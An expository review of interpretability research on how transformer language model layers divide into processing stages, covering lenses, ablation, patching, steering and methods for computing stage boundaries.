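# Processing stages in transformer language models and where to intervene

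## Layers, processing stages and interventions

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It has a stack of layers, usually a dozen to several dozen, which share a design but differ in their learned weights. Every piece of text passes through all of them in order. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, have found many signs that layers at different depths do different work. Early layers tend to encode local, surface-level information, and deeper layers integrate more abstract and contextual information (*Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models*, 2026). Some researchers divide the stack into stages, contiguous runs of layers that each do one kind of work. Lad, Lee and colleagues proposed four stages in *The Remarkable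 Robustness of LLMs* (2024). Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues later proposed three, according to *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026).

If layers do different work, can a repeatable procedure find the divisions between them, and can those divisions be used to choose where to intervene? Someone who wants to make a model flatter its users less, or to correct a false fact stored in it, has to decide which layers to change, and a poor choice may do nothing or spoil the output. A reliable map of stages would narrow the search. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models with fewer than 35 billion parameters, because the methods need access to internal activations, and much of it comes from recent preprints. It is not yet known whether the largest commercial models divide in the same way.

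### One token's path through the layers

A competent model continues the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for every entry in its vocabulary. The row for "of" becomes the starting vector, $h_0$, at the last position. This vector contains no information yet about Seattle or the Space Needle.

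Each layer then adds to this vector:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output}_\ell + \text{MLP output}_\ell$$

The attention part weighs the earlier positions and brings in a mixture of information from them. Information from "Space Needle" can reach the position of "of" only through attention. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward network) transforms the information at each position separately. In most models the MLP acts after the attention part has added its output, although the Pythia models run the two in parallel. Both parts normalise their input first, a step the equation leaves out. The running vector $h_\ell$ is the residual stream.

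After the last layer, $L$, the model turns the vector into a prediction:

$$p = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$$

LN is a final normalisation. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ produces one score for each vocabulary entry, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. If the model predicts correctly, "Seattle" gets the highest probability. The model appends a token to the text and runs again to predict the next one.

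Because each layer only adds to the vector it receives, the final vector equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use this to split the score of a predicted token into one contribution per component. They also describe how the addition leaves routes around each layer. In a two-layer, attention-only network, information can reach the output through neither layer, through the first alone, through the second alone, or through both. Deleting one layer leaves two of these four routes open, which helps explain why a trained model can still produce sensible text after a researcher deletes a layer. These routes are also a reason to doubt that stages have sharp boundaries, since a late layer can work on information that bypassed the earlier ones.

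Models differ in how many layers they have, so researchers often compare them by relative depth, a layer's index divided by the number of layers. Layer 12 of 24 and layer 24 of 48 both have a relative depth of 0.5. This comparison works well only if the stages lengthen in proportion to the number of layers. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) reports that they did not in the two model families studied. The first and last of the paper's three stages grew little in deeper models, and the middle stage took up most of the extra layers.

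### Tools for reading and changing a layer

Some tools decode what a layer's activations contain. One is the probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on one layer's activations to predict some property of the text. For instance, Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences, one about a river and one about a robbery.

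The logit lens needs no training. It applies the final readout to an intermediate layer, computing $W_U\,\text{LN}(h_\ell)$ as if the model ended there. If it already ranks "Seattle" first at layer 20 of 32, the answer is readable at that depth in the model's own output vocabulary. Early layers, however, may hold information in a form that the final readout does not fit. The tuned lens therefore adds a learned linear correction for each layer and applies the readout to

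$$\tilde h_\ell = (I + A_\ell)\,h_\ell + b_\ell$$

where training chooses the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ so that the prediction comes as close as possible to the model's final one. With both at zero, the tuned lens reduces to the logit lens.

The tuned lens and the logit lens can give very different results. In two models of 32 billion parameters, Lombardo and colleagues found that a tuned lens ranked the model's eventual token first at roughly 20% of positions as early as layer 1, while the logit lens recovered almost nothing until the final stage. Some of that gap may come from the tuned lens itself. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that a probe can learn the task instead of uncovering what the model represents. The same concern seems to apply to the tuned lens, since it has a full matrix of learned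 weights at every layer.

To compare two predictions, researchers commonly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they part:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_w p(w)\,\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

Suppose the intact model gives "Seattle" a probability of 90% and everything else 10%, while a damaged copy gives "Seattle" 50% and everything else 50%. If we treat these as the only two outcomes, the KL divergence is about 0.37, using natural logarithms. The tuned lens is trained to minimize this divergence, and researchers also use it to measure the harm an intervention does.

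Other tools change the activations and measure the effect. Ablation removes a component's contribution. For example, researchers can skip layer 10, so that $h_{10} = h_9$, and check whether the probability of "Seattle" falls. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. In a well-known version that Zhang and colleagues describe, researchers add enough noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" that the model no longer predicts "Seattle", then copy a single activation from the clean run into the noisy one. If the model predicts "Seattle" again, the activation at that layer and position carries information that the answer depends on.

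A steering vector pushes the model toward a behaviour instead of testing for a cause. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, build theirs from $N$ pairs of responses to the same prompts, where one response in each pair shows the behaviour (activation $a_i^+$) and the other does not ($a_i^-$):

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^+ - a_i^-\right), \qquad h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\, v_\ell$$

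The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. With pairs of flattering and non-flattering answers, a positive $\alpha$ should make the model flatter more and a negative one should make it flatter less.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents an activation as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary. The dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. One feature might respond to text about food. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a task, such as the sparse set of attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 Medium that completes "The official language of France is" with "French".

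Localisation means assigning a function, a fact or a behaviour to particular layers or components, and some tools give stronger evidence for it than others. Zhang and colleagues rate the logit lens as correlational evidence and probing as weak evidence of causation. They rate patching and ablation as strong evidence, but note that these methods take a lot of computation, since each component tested needs its own pass through the model, and can introduce artefacts. So a probe that reads a property well at layer 15 does not guarantee that changing layer 15 will alter the model's behaviour. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) selects layers separately for detection and steering. It uses a detection score to choose a single layer for recognising a behaviour, and a measured causal effect to choose a block of five neighbouring layers for steering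 it, because the effect of steering spread across adjacent layers.

### What would count as a stage

A proposed stage can pass or fail four separate tests:

1. The layers inside the stage resemble each other more than they resemble the layers outside it.
2. A rule that the researchers fixed in advance finds the boundary.
3. The same intervention has different effects on the two sides of the boundary.
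4. The pattern recurs in other model families, that is, in models with a different architecture and training recipe.

Resemblance is the easiest of these to obtain, because each layer adds its output to everything that earlier layers have accumulated. Neighbouring layers therefore look alike almost regardless of what they do. An update at right angles to the residual stream and a third of its length still leaves a cosine similarity of 0.95 between the vectors before and after. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) reports that layer similarity in GPT-2 was low in the first quarter of the stack (0.35 to 0.55) and settled at 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle half. In a control with random embeddings, it exceeded 0.92 at every layer. The control supports the view that training shapes the similarity profile, but it also means that similarity was highest where no division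 was visible.

The same work places its stage boundaries at one quarter and three quarters of the depth in every model. This rule is easy to reproduce, but it would give the same boundaries for a network with no stages. Lombardo and colleagues do better by finding the bends in a measured similarity curve. However, they look for one bend in each half of the stack, so their method always returns two boundaries. They had to argue for the number of stages separately, by checking that the curve rises, levels off and falls.

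Interventions give stronger evidence that layers differ, but not necessarily that there is a boundary between them. Lad and colleagues found that deleting the first or last layers did far more damage than deleting middle ones. But sensitivity could change gradually with depth, with no natural line between the regions. Position alone may also explain part of the difference, because only the first layer works directly on the embeddings and all later layers depend on its output. Two stages can also do different work and be equally robust to deletion. Lad and colleagues used other measurements, including probes and the logit lens, to divide the robust middle layers into stages.

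A pattern that recurs across models may not confirm a particular set of stages. In *Transformer Stages*, a teaching page, Kowshik and Loftus (2024) compare the four-stage account with work by Emily Cheng and colleagues, who estimated the intrinsic dimension of each layer's activations (roughly, the number of independent coordinates needed to describe them). In five language models, the estimate peaked in the middle layers. The peak was absent in untrained models and disappeared on random text, so it seems to be a real product of training, but it identifies only one distinct region, not four. The peak also came earlier in better models, which counts against defining any stage boundary as a fixed relative depth.

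Results differ for models other than ordinary language models. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) covers tabular foundation models, which make predictions from tables of data. The researchers also found blocks of similar layers, but argued that the stages fall at different depths than in language models and can overlap. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* covers models that pass the residual stream through the same layers repeatedly. The residual stream compression expected from the three-stage account did not appear consistently in these models. Lad and colleagues describe their own stage boundaries as approximate and accept that several stages may share a layer.

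How much each test matters depends on the use. An engineer steering one model does not need the stages to recur across model families, provided that the intervention test holds for the behaviour in question. A claim about how transformers in general process text requires both recurrence across families and a boundary rule that other researchers can apply.

### Two meanings of "reasoning phase"

The phrase "reasoning phase" can refer to a run of layers in which a model does the reasoning for a single token, or to a passage in the text the model writes while working through a problem, such as one that checks an earlier result or abandons a failed approach. Calling the run of layers a "stage" and the kind of passage a "reasoning step type" avoids this ambiguity.

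In a grid with one column per token and one row per layer, a stage is a horizontal band of rows, and a passage where the model checks its work is a group of neighbouring columns. A model with 32 layers that writes 500 tokens of reasoning makes 500 forward passes, and every token in the checking passage goes through all 32 layers. Finding that passage therefore doesn't show which layers do the checking, and knowing what each layer does is not enough to predict where in the text the model will backtrack.

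A single experiment can involve both directions of the grid, layers and token positions. Zhang and colleagues describe a study by Galichin and colleagues, who ranked sparse-autoencoder features by how often and how strongly they were active at "reasoning moments", marked by tokens such as "Wait" or "Therefore". The study selected token positions by the words in the text, while the features came from the layer the autoencoder was trained on. Amplifying the features related to reflection made the output longer and improved the model's reasoning performance. This is decent evidence that the features influence written reasoning. To show that their layer is special, someone would have to run the same experiment at other layers and get a weaker result.

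### Inspection, layer sweeps and computed scores

Researchers who need to pick a layer often start by plotting some quantity against depth, or reading a set of reasoning traces, and marking where something appears to change. This kind of inspection is quick and can catch patterns that nobody thought to measure. But two analysts may mark different places in the same plot, with no written rule for deciding between them.

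A layer sweep tries the intervention at every candidate layer and keeps the layer that scores best. Two teams that run the same sweep on the same model, with the same data and scoring, should arrive at the same layer, apart from any randomness in the generated text. For this reason, sweeps should not be grouped with inspection as "manual" methods. Sweeps require many runs, however. Hundia and colleagues tested 22 layers at five strengths, or 110 steered runs for one behaviour in one model. Across five behaviours and three models, the multiple-choice experiments alone took 1,650 runs. Researchers also have to choose which layers to include, and the team tested only layers 10 to 31 because earlier work had found relatively weak steering outside that range.

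A layer sweep does not always identify a single best layer, so the final choice may require judgement. *DimSteer* (2026), a tool for adjusting the style of generated writing, was tested at six layers of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on four prompts and three stylistic directions, 72 configurations in all, with another language model as judge. No layer was best for every prompt and direction. Layers 18 to 24 gave the most consistent balance between visible steering and fluent text. The developers chose layer 21 as representative, but said they did not consider it the best layer for other models or prompts. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* instead uses an explicit rule, selecting the five adjacent layers with the largest summed effect.

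A computed score can replace most of the trials. Each layer is scored from activations or weights, and the highest-scoring layers are selected. *TopoSteer* (2026), for example, calculates its score from the same stored activations that yield the steering vectors, so it needs no steering trials to choose layers. Such a score can be as repeatable as a sweep with far fewer trials, but it only predicts where steering will work, and interventions are needed to test that prediction. Some searching may also still be necessary. Hundia and colleagues, who score layers by how well the two sets of activations separate, still tried five strengths at each layer they selected.

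Like any other computed quantity proposed as a guide to intervention, a stage boundary set by a fixed rule should identify layers where intervening works about as well as it does at the best layers found by a sweep. Agreement with an analyst's reading of a plot is a much weaker test, because the analyst may have been wrong about where the intervention works.

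## Deleting and swapping layers to find four stages

Lad and colleagues first posted their four-stage account in 2024, using models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. The 2025 version, which appeared at NeurIPS, adds Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 and covers 16 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12 to 48 layers. They began by testing how much damage a model can tolerate, and proposed the four stages afterwards to explain the results.

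### What deletion and swapping measure

Let $F_\ell(h)$ stand for everything that layer $\ell$ adds to the residual stream when it receives the vector $h$. In an intact model, layers $\ell$ and $\ell+1$ together turn $h$ into

$$h + F_\ell(h) + F_{\ell+1}\big(h + F_\ell(h)\big)$$

Deleting layer $\ell$ leaves $h + F_{\ell+1}(h)$. Swapping the two layers gives

$$h + F_{\ell+1}(h) + F_\ell\big(h + F_{\ell+1}(h)\big)$$

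Deleting a layer tests whether the model needs that layer's contribution. Swapping two adjacent layers tests whether their order matters, since both still run but each receives a slightly different input from the one it had in training. If neither layer depends on what the other adds, the swap changes nothing.

The researchers ran the altered models, without retraining them, on one million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. They compared each altered model with the intact one mainly by KL divergence, top-1 agreement and entropy. Top-1 agreement is the share of positions where both models rank the same token first. Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is, which helps distinguish a broken model that confidently repeats one wrong token from one that spreads its probability over much of the vocabulary.

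The altered models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 predictions. The paper does not break this range down by layer, but the range cannot include the first layer, because deleting or swapping that layer was catastrophic in every model and led to very high-entropy predictions. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, though GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. The middle layers tolerated both interventions, and swapping them did less harm than deleting them. Three benchmarks, covering commonsense, science questions and word prediction, showed a similar trend, but none of them requires long written reasoning, which needs separate pruning experiments.

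Lad and colleagues think the mild effect of swaps suggests that some operations can run in either order, but say that this needs more experiments. Small layer updates would be enough to produce the same effect. If $F_\ell(h)$ is small compared with $h$, layer $\ell+1$ receives nearly the same input before and after the swap. Swaps could therefore have a mild effect even if neighbouring layers do quite different things.

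These results rest mainly on eight models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, with some deletion results for Phi. The signals that distinguish the four stages come mostly from other measurements:

| Stage | Claimed function | Main signal |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine fragments and nearby tokens into words and entities | Attention to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of meaning from context | Probing accuracy; patching results from earlier work |
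| Prediction ensembling | Turn those features into candidate next tokens | Prediction neurons; falling entropy |
| Residual sharpening | Remove features that add noise to the prediction | Suppression neurons; large MLP outputs |

### The evidence for detokenization

A tokenizer may cut a word into fragments that mean little separately, so the model has to combine them. Lad and colleagues measured how much each layer attends to the preceding 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens, and found that early layers concentrate on nearby tokens while deeper layers attend to tokens further back. They also compared 16-token sequences that end in a four-token word with sequences whose last four tokens do not form a single word. In the sequences ending in a four-token word, one attention head in an early layer of Pythia 2.8B moved information from the earlier fragments to the last one, which attended most strongly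 to the first fragment. The other sequences did not show this pattern.

Attention to nearby tokens could serve many purposes, however. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, looked for a more specific sign in the weights of GPT-2 small, without running any text through it. In this model, the vector that enters the first layer is the sum of a token embedding $e$ and a position embedding $p$, which encodes the token's place in the text. Substituting this sum into the formula for attention scores splits the score that the token at position $i$ gives to an earlier token at position $j$ into six terms. Three of them bear on detokenization:

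$$\frac{e_i W e_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}, \qquad \frac{p_i W p_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}, \qquad \frac{b\, p_j^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $W$ and $b$ come from the attention head's weights, and $\sigma$ is a normalising factor. The first term compares the two tokens regardless of their positions, and the other two depend on position. If the first layer helps reassemble words, the first term should be large for fragments of the same word, and the position terms should favour nearby tokens.

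Both predictions held for some heads. The researchers fixed the later token as "iens" and scored all 50,257 vocabulary entries as possible earlier tokens. In head 7, the two highest scores went to "sap" and "Al", as in "sapiens" and "Aliens". They then checked every token in the vocabulary against counts of adjacent pairs in a large web corpus. Head 7 separated frequent pairs from the rest with an AUROC of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four of the twelve heads scored below 0.5, including one that mostly matched tokens with copies of themselves. Together, the position terms favoured nearby tokens. On real text, head 7's attention followed the pattern predicted from the weights.

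This is a stronger test than an attention plot because it doesn't depend on which sentences someone chose. But it only shows where the first layer tends to attend, not whether the model forms a usable representation of the word. It also doesn't explain how the model avoids joining neighbouring words that should stay separate. The method needs learned position embeddings like GPT-2's, and part of it relies on bias terms that newer models such as Llama 3 lack.

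Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, supply the missing causal evidence. They took words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token and split them artificially, for example "poor" into "po" and "or". If the model reassembles the word, the residual stream at "or" should come to resemble the one it produces for the unsplit word. They checked this near the end of the layer stack. They then paired splits that worked well with splits that worked badly but ended in the same fragment, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". Because the last fragment is the same, any difference there must come from what attention brings over from the first.

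Copying a single attention output at the model's second layer from the "poor" run into the "error" run moved the result toward "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, the patch closed 53% of the gap on average. When the pairs shared their first fragment instead, as "folder" and "food" do, patching attention closed 1% of the gap and patching the MLP output closed 53%. Attention seems to carry information about the earlier fragment, which the MLP then combines with the last one. A similar patch between ordinary two-word phrases ("the cat" and "a cat") closed only 6% of the gap, so early attention does not have the same effect on every pair of tokens.

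The same division of labour appeared in all twelve models tested, from eight families, but its depth varied. Models with rotary position embeddings, which give attention direct access to the distance between tokens, closed 80% of the gap within 1 to 5 layers, while models with learned position embeddings needed 5 to 10. In Llama 2, words split into more fragments also needed more layers. Counting layers from zero, the model reached 80% by layer 2 for words in two fragments and by layer 6 for words in six.

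Detokenization is therefore the best supported of the four stages, but these results are also evidence against a fixed end to it. The 80% rule is explicit and repeatable, but the layer it returns depends on the word. It also applies only to words with a single-token form, so it excludes the rare words and names that the tokenizer always splits. The stage also seems unlikely to end at the same relative depth in every model, since the models that Lad and colleagues studied use both kinds of position embedding.

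### The evidence for the later stages

The evidence for feature engineering is more indirect. Lad and colleagues trained their word-meaning probe at every layer and found that its accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. Over the same early and middle layers, logit-lens predictions stayed spread across many tokens. They conclude that the model has built features of meaning by the middle layers but has not yet turned them into a prediction. The probing signal is weak, with plotted accuracies of roughly 50% to 65% where guessing would give 50%. The patching results that place factual information in middle-layer MLPs come from earlier studies of model editing. The logit lens may also miss predictions that a tuned lens would find, so flat logit-lens curves are weak evidence that the model is not yet predicting anything.

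Around the midpoint, the logit-lens entropy begins to fall and the intermediate prediction moves steadily closer to the final one. Prediction neurons begin to appear at about the same depth. Each MLP neuron writes along a fixed vector $w_{\text{out}}$, so the product $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ gives its direct effect on the score of every vocabulary entry. A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a few tokens and barely affects the rest, while a suppression neuron strongly lowers a few. Researchers can sort neurons into these types automatically using the kurtosis of the effects (how far a few extreme values dominate) and their skew (whether those values are positive or negative).

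To test whether such neurons work together, the researchers trained probes on 32 prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token ends in "-ing". Some individual suppression neurons did about as well as the model's own prediction. Probes that combined several prediction neurons did better than any single neuron and sometimes better than the model, though they had the advantage of being trained on this one question. This shows that the information is spread over several neurons, but the model may not combine them the way the probes do.

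The density of prediction neurons peaks about 85% of the way through the model and falls over the last 10% of layers, while the model's prediction keeps converging. In the last few layers, suppression neurons become more common than prediction neurons, and the size of the MLP outputs peaks. Lad and colleagues assigned these layers to a separate stage, residual sharpening. The abstract of the NeurIPS version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, renames the stage "residual calibration" and calls the whole account a hypothesis, whereas the earlier abstract called it a framework.

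One experiment tested the sharpening idea by running each layer in a block of five twice in a row. A shorter block of layers 5 to 7, for example, would run in the order 5-5-6-6-7-7. Repeating blocks anywhere in the second half of the model lowered the entropy of the final prediction, which fits the claim that late layers make predictions more definite. But the second half includes both of the last two proposed stages, so the experiment gives little reason to put a boundary between them.

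### Drawing the boundaries

Lad and colleagues chose the stage boundaries by reading several curves together, without a formula. They plotted quantities against relative depth, including the damage from deleting each layer, attention to the previous five tokens and the densities of the two kinds of neuron. They also compared layers using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same set of inputs, and found blocks of similar layers in models including GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B.

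The midpoint boundary has the most support. The evidence includes the falling entropy, the first prediction neurons and a result from the swapping experiments. The researchers compared what a swapped layer wrote to the residual stream with what the layer normally in that position writes. About halfway through Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, the similarity dropped sharply, which suggests that layers could no longer stand in for their neighbours. However, in the second half, Pythia's attention heads came to write in unrelated directions, while GPT-2's became more alike.

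The location of the last boundary depends on which curve is used. In the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL, the peak at 85% would fall near layer 41, and the last 10% would start near layer 43. The layer where suppression neurons overtake prediction neurons could differ from both. A two-layer difference could matter to someone choosing a single layer to change, though it may not matter for a description of how models work. The boundary between the first two stages is even harder to place, because attention to nearby tokens fades gradually.

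The curves are also not independent evidence, because logit-lens entropy, the divergence from the final prediction and the neuron counts all use the unembedding matrix $W_U$. Anything that makes early layers unreadable through that matrix would affect all of them, so some agreement between them is expected just because they share it.

Averaging over tokens also hides whether individual tokens pass from one stage to the next abruptly or gradually. The average would be a smooth curve whether tokens changed abruptly at different layers or all changed gradually. Lad and colleagues accept that individual tokens may follow different paths from the aggregate, and the results on longer words suggest that they do in the first stage. Later methods compute a boundary instead of reading the curves together, but any that start from averages over tokens have the same problem.

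### Similar layers that average out errors

A robust middle does not have to contain stages. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, compare three accounts of what a model gains from depth:

- In compositional assembly, each layer builds more abstract features out of those below it.
- In procedural assembly, the layers take small steps along a smooth path, so that neighbouring updates should point in similar directions.
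- In ensemble averaging, many layers make similar attempts at the same transformation, and their errors partly cancel.

They measured the angle between the residual stream before and after each layer. In Pythia 410M, the first and last layers turned the vector by close to a right angle. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers each turned it by a similar, much smaller amount. Most of the exceptions seemed to be the first tokens of documents. In deeper Pythia models, the middle layers turned the vector less, with the average angle roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. Compositional assembly would instead predict that a deeper model keeps the early layers of a shallower one and adds new kinds of work on top. Updates from neighbouring layers pointed in largely unrelated directions, which counts against the idea that the residual stream follows a smooth path.

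Their other evidence is about how the model's prediction error, or loss, falls with depth. Suppose each of $\ell$ layers contributes an independent error of size about $1/\ell$. Independent errors partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of their number:

$$\sqrt{\ell}\times\frac{1}{\ell} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\ell}}$$

Near the best attainable prediction, the loss rises with the square of this error, which gives a depth-related loss of about $1/\ell$, so doubling the number of layers should halve it. The researchers fitted about 200 results from the Chinchilla models, a set of language models of many sizes, with separate terms for width, depth and training data. The depth term fell as $1/\ell^{1.2}$, with an uncertainty of 0.3 on the exponent, which is consistent with the exponent of 1 expected from averaging.

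These results do not rule out other explanations. Liu and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a deeper one whose layers followed a smooth path. The exponent was close to 1, the value that averaging predicts, before training converged, and approached 3 afterwards. Convergence was especially slow when the target predictions were sharply peaked. Liu and colleagues dismiss the smooth path for language models because they are interested in converged training, but it is not obvious whether large models are trained that far. They also say that they cannot rigorously exclude other mechanisms with the same scaling.

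The assumption of independent errors may be wrong for some models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions in five of the seven major open models they examined. Layers that partly undo their neighbours' work aren't independent attempts at the same task. The middle of such a model could still tolerate damage, but averaging would at best partly explain why.

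Averaging and stages may also be compatible. Liu and colleagues allow that layers may form functional groups that do different work, with averaging inside each group. They repeated a patching experiment on the Space Needle prompt in Pythia 12B and found two groups, an earlier one that retrieves information about the Space Needle and a later one that extracts "Seattle". On this view, which is close to a stage account, extra depth would mostly enlarge the groups. The remaining disagreement is about how many distinct groups the middle layers contain and whether they are the same for every task.

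Swapping neighbouring layers can hardly show whether the stages are real, because in a 32-layer model with four stages, only three of the 31 neighbouring pairs cross a boundary. A better experiment would swap layers that are further apart, say four layers, and compare pairs inside a proposed stage with pairs that straddle its boundary. The two kinds of pairs would have to match in distance and in the size of their layers' updates. If the stages are real, swaps across a boundary should do clearly more damage. If the whole middle is one group of similar layers, it should make no difference whether a swap there crosses a proposed boundary. If the damage rises smoothly with distance, wherever the pair lies, that would suggest the layers change gradually.

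The kind of damage could also help show whether the middle layers form separate stages. If they do, deleting several feature-engineering layers should make word meanings harder for a probe to read in later layers. Deleting the same number of prediction-ensembling layers should leave those meanings readable but make the final prediction less certain. If the whole middle does the same averaging, both deletions should cause much the same mixture of harm, in proportion to the number of layers deleted. An experimenter would need to fix the boundaries before running either test, since it is easy to find a damaging swap afterwards and claim it marks a boundary.

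## Computing stage boundaries from where predictions can be read

Lad and colleagues read the boundaries of their four stages off several curves. *Deep Learning Approach for Knee Point Detection on Noisy Data* (2024), which covers methods for finding bends in curves, describes marking these bends by eye as highly subjective and non-repeatable. Lombardo and colleagues use a fixed calculation instead. They train a tuned lens at every layer, find which directions in the residual stream each lens corrects most strongly, and measure how much those directions change from one layer to the next. A rule then places two boundaries where the resulting curve bends.

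### From tuned lenses to a similarity curve

The researchers trained lenses for eight models from two families, Qwen2.5 and OLMo2, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used the same settings for every lens and the same 226 million tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and encyclopaedia articles. Training on a server with two graphics processors took a few hours for a 1-billion-parameter model and about four days for a 32-billion-parameter model. Finding the boundaries then requires only the weights of the trained lenses.

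A tuned lens corrects the vector $h_\ell$ by adding $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ to it. The term $b_\ell$ moves every vector by the same amount, so the researchers set it aside and factor the matrix by singular value decomposition:

$$A_\ell = U_\ell\,\Sigma_\ell\,V_\ell^\top$$

This splits the matrix into separate operations. Each operation takes the part of $h_\ell$ along one direction (a column of $V_\ell$, or right singular vector), multiplies it by a number from the diagonal of $\Sigma_\ell$, and outputs the result along another direction (a column of $U_\ell$). The larger the number, the more strongly the lens corrects that part of $h_\ell$.

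Lombardo and colleagues keep the $k$ input directions with the largest numbers and call the space they span the "predictive readout subspace". They set $k$ as a percentage of the width $d$ of the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, where $d$ is 1,536, 5% is about 77 directions. In earlier work, the same three researchers found that a lens limited to 3–10% of the width could match a full one, so a small share of the directions seems to be enough.

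To compare neighbouring layers, they compute the principal angles between the two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle left among directions at right angles to that first pair, and so on up to $k$. Readout subspace similarity is the mean cosine of these angles:

$$\text{RSS}_\ell = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{r=1}^{k}\cos\theta_r^{(\ell)}$$

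For example, two planes in ordinary space that meet at 60° share a line. Their principal angles are 0° and 60°, with cosines of 1 and 0.5, so the similarity is the average, 0.75. Identical subspaces score 1, and subspaces score 0 when every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other.

Two random subspaces would still score above 0. The squared cosine between them averages $k/d$, so their expected similarity is at most $\sqrt{k/d}$, which is about 0.22 when $k$ is 5% of the width, 0.39 at 15% and 0.71 at 50%. Lombardo and colleagues give no chance level, which makes the height of their curves hard to interpret, although the shape of a curve at a fixed $k$ doesn't depend on the chance level. The curves also flatten as $k$ grows, because two subspaces that each fill half the space tend to overlap a lot. A very small $k$ gives noisy curves, so the researchers settled on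 5%, 10% and 15% as a compromise.

The name "predictive readout subspace" is slightly misleading, because the calculation uses only $A_\ell$, while the full lens applies $I + A_\ell$. If information already lies in a direction the final readout uses, the lens doesn't have to correct it, and that direction can be missing from the subspace even if it is useful for prediction. This matters most in the last layers, where the logit lens begins to work and the tuned lens has less to correct. The similarity score ignores the size of the correction, so the fall at the end of the curve could come partly from comparing the leading directions of small, unstable corrections. Training each lens twice, with the text in a different order, would show how stable those directions are.

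### Finding a bend in each half

A model with $L$ layers has $L-1$ pairs of neighbours, so the curve has $L-1$ points. Lombardo and colleagues smooth it with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation is two layers. They then use the chord rule from Kneedle, a general method for finding bends. The rule draws a straight line, the chord, between the two ends of a curve and picks the point furthest from it. To get two boundaries, they cut the curve at $m = \lfloor L/2 \rfloor$ and apply the rule to each half:

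$$b_1 = \underset{1 \le \ell \le m}{\arg\max}\; D_1(\ell), \qquad b_2 = \underset{m \le \ell \le L-1}{\arg\max}\; D_2(\ell)$$

Here $D_1(\ell)$ is the distance from the curve at layer $\ell$ to the chord of the first half, and $D_2(\ell)$ is the distance to the chord of the second half.

This example uses an invented ten-layer model with the nine smoothed similarity values below. The midpoint is layer 5, so the first chord runs from layer 1 to layer 5 and the second from layer 5 to layer 9.

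| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Chord | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.12 | **0.14** | 0.08 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.13 | **0.14** | 0 |

Within each half, the distance to the chord is proportional to the vertical gap, so comparing the gaps is enough. The largest gap is at layer 3 in the first half and layer 8 in the second. If each stage ends at its boundary, the three stages are layers 1–3, 4–8 and 9–10. In both halves, another layer has a gap almost as large. For example, if the similarity at layer 2 were 0.65 instead of 0.62, its gap would be 0.15 and the first boundary would move to layer 2.

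The researchers repeat the procedure for the three values of $k$. For each boundary, they take the most common of the three answers, or the median if all three differ.

### Boundaries in eight models

On average, the first stage took up 19.8 ± 6.9% of the depth, the middle stage 59.0 ± 12.4% and the last stage 21.2 ± 8.6%. Changing $k$ moved the boundaries by one to three layers. Even when $k$ ranged from 1% to 50% of the width, the standard deviation of the estimates was no more than 3.9% of the depth. In a 30-layer model, however, an average first stage would have about six layers, so a three-layer shift would be half its length.

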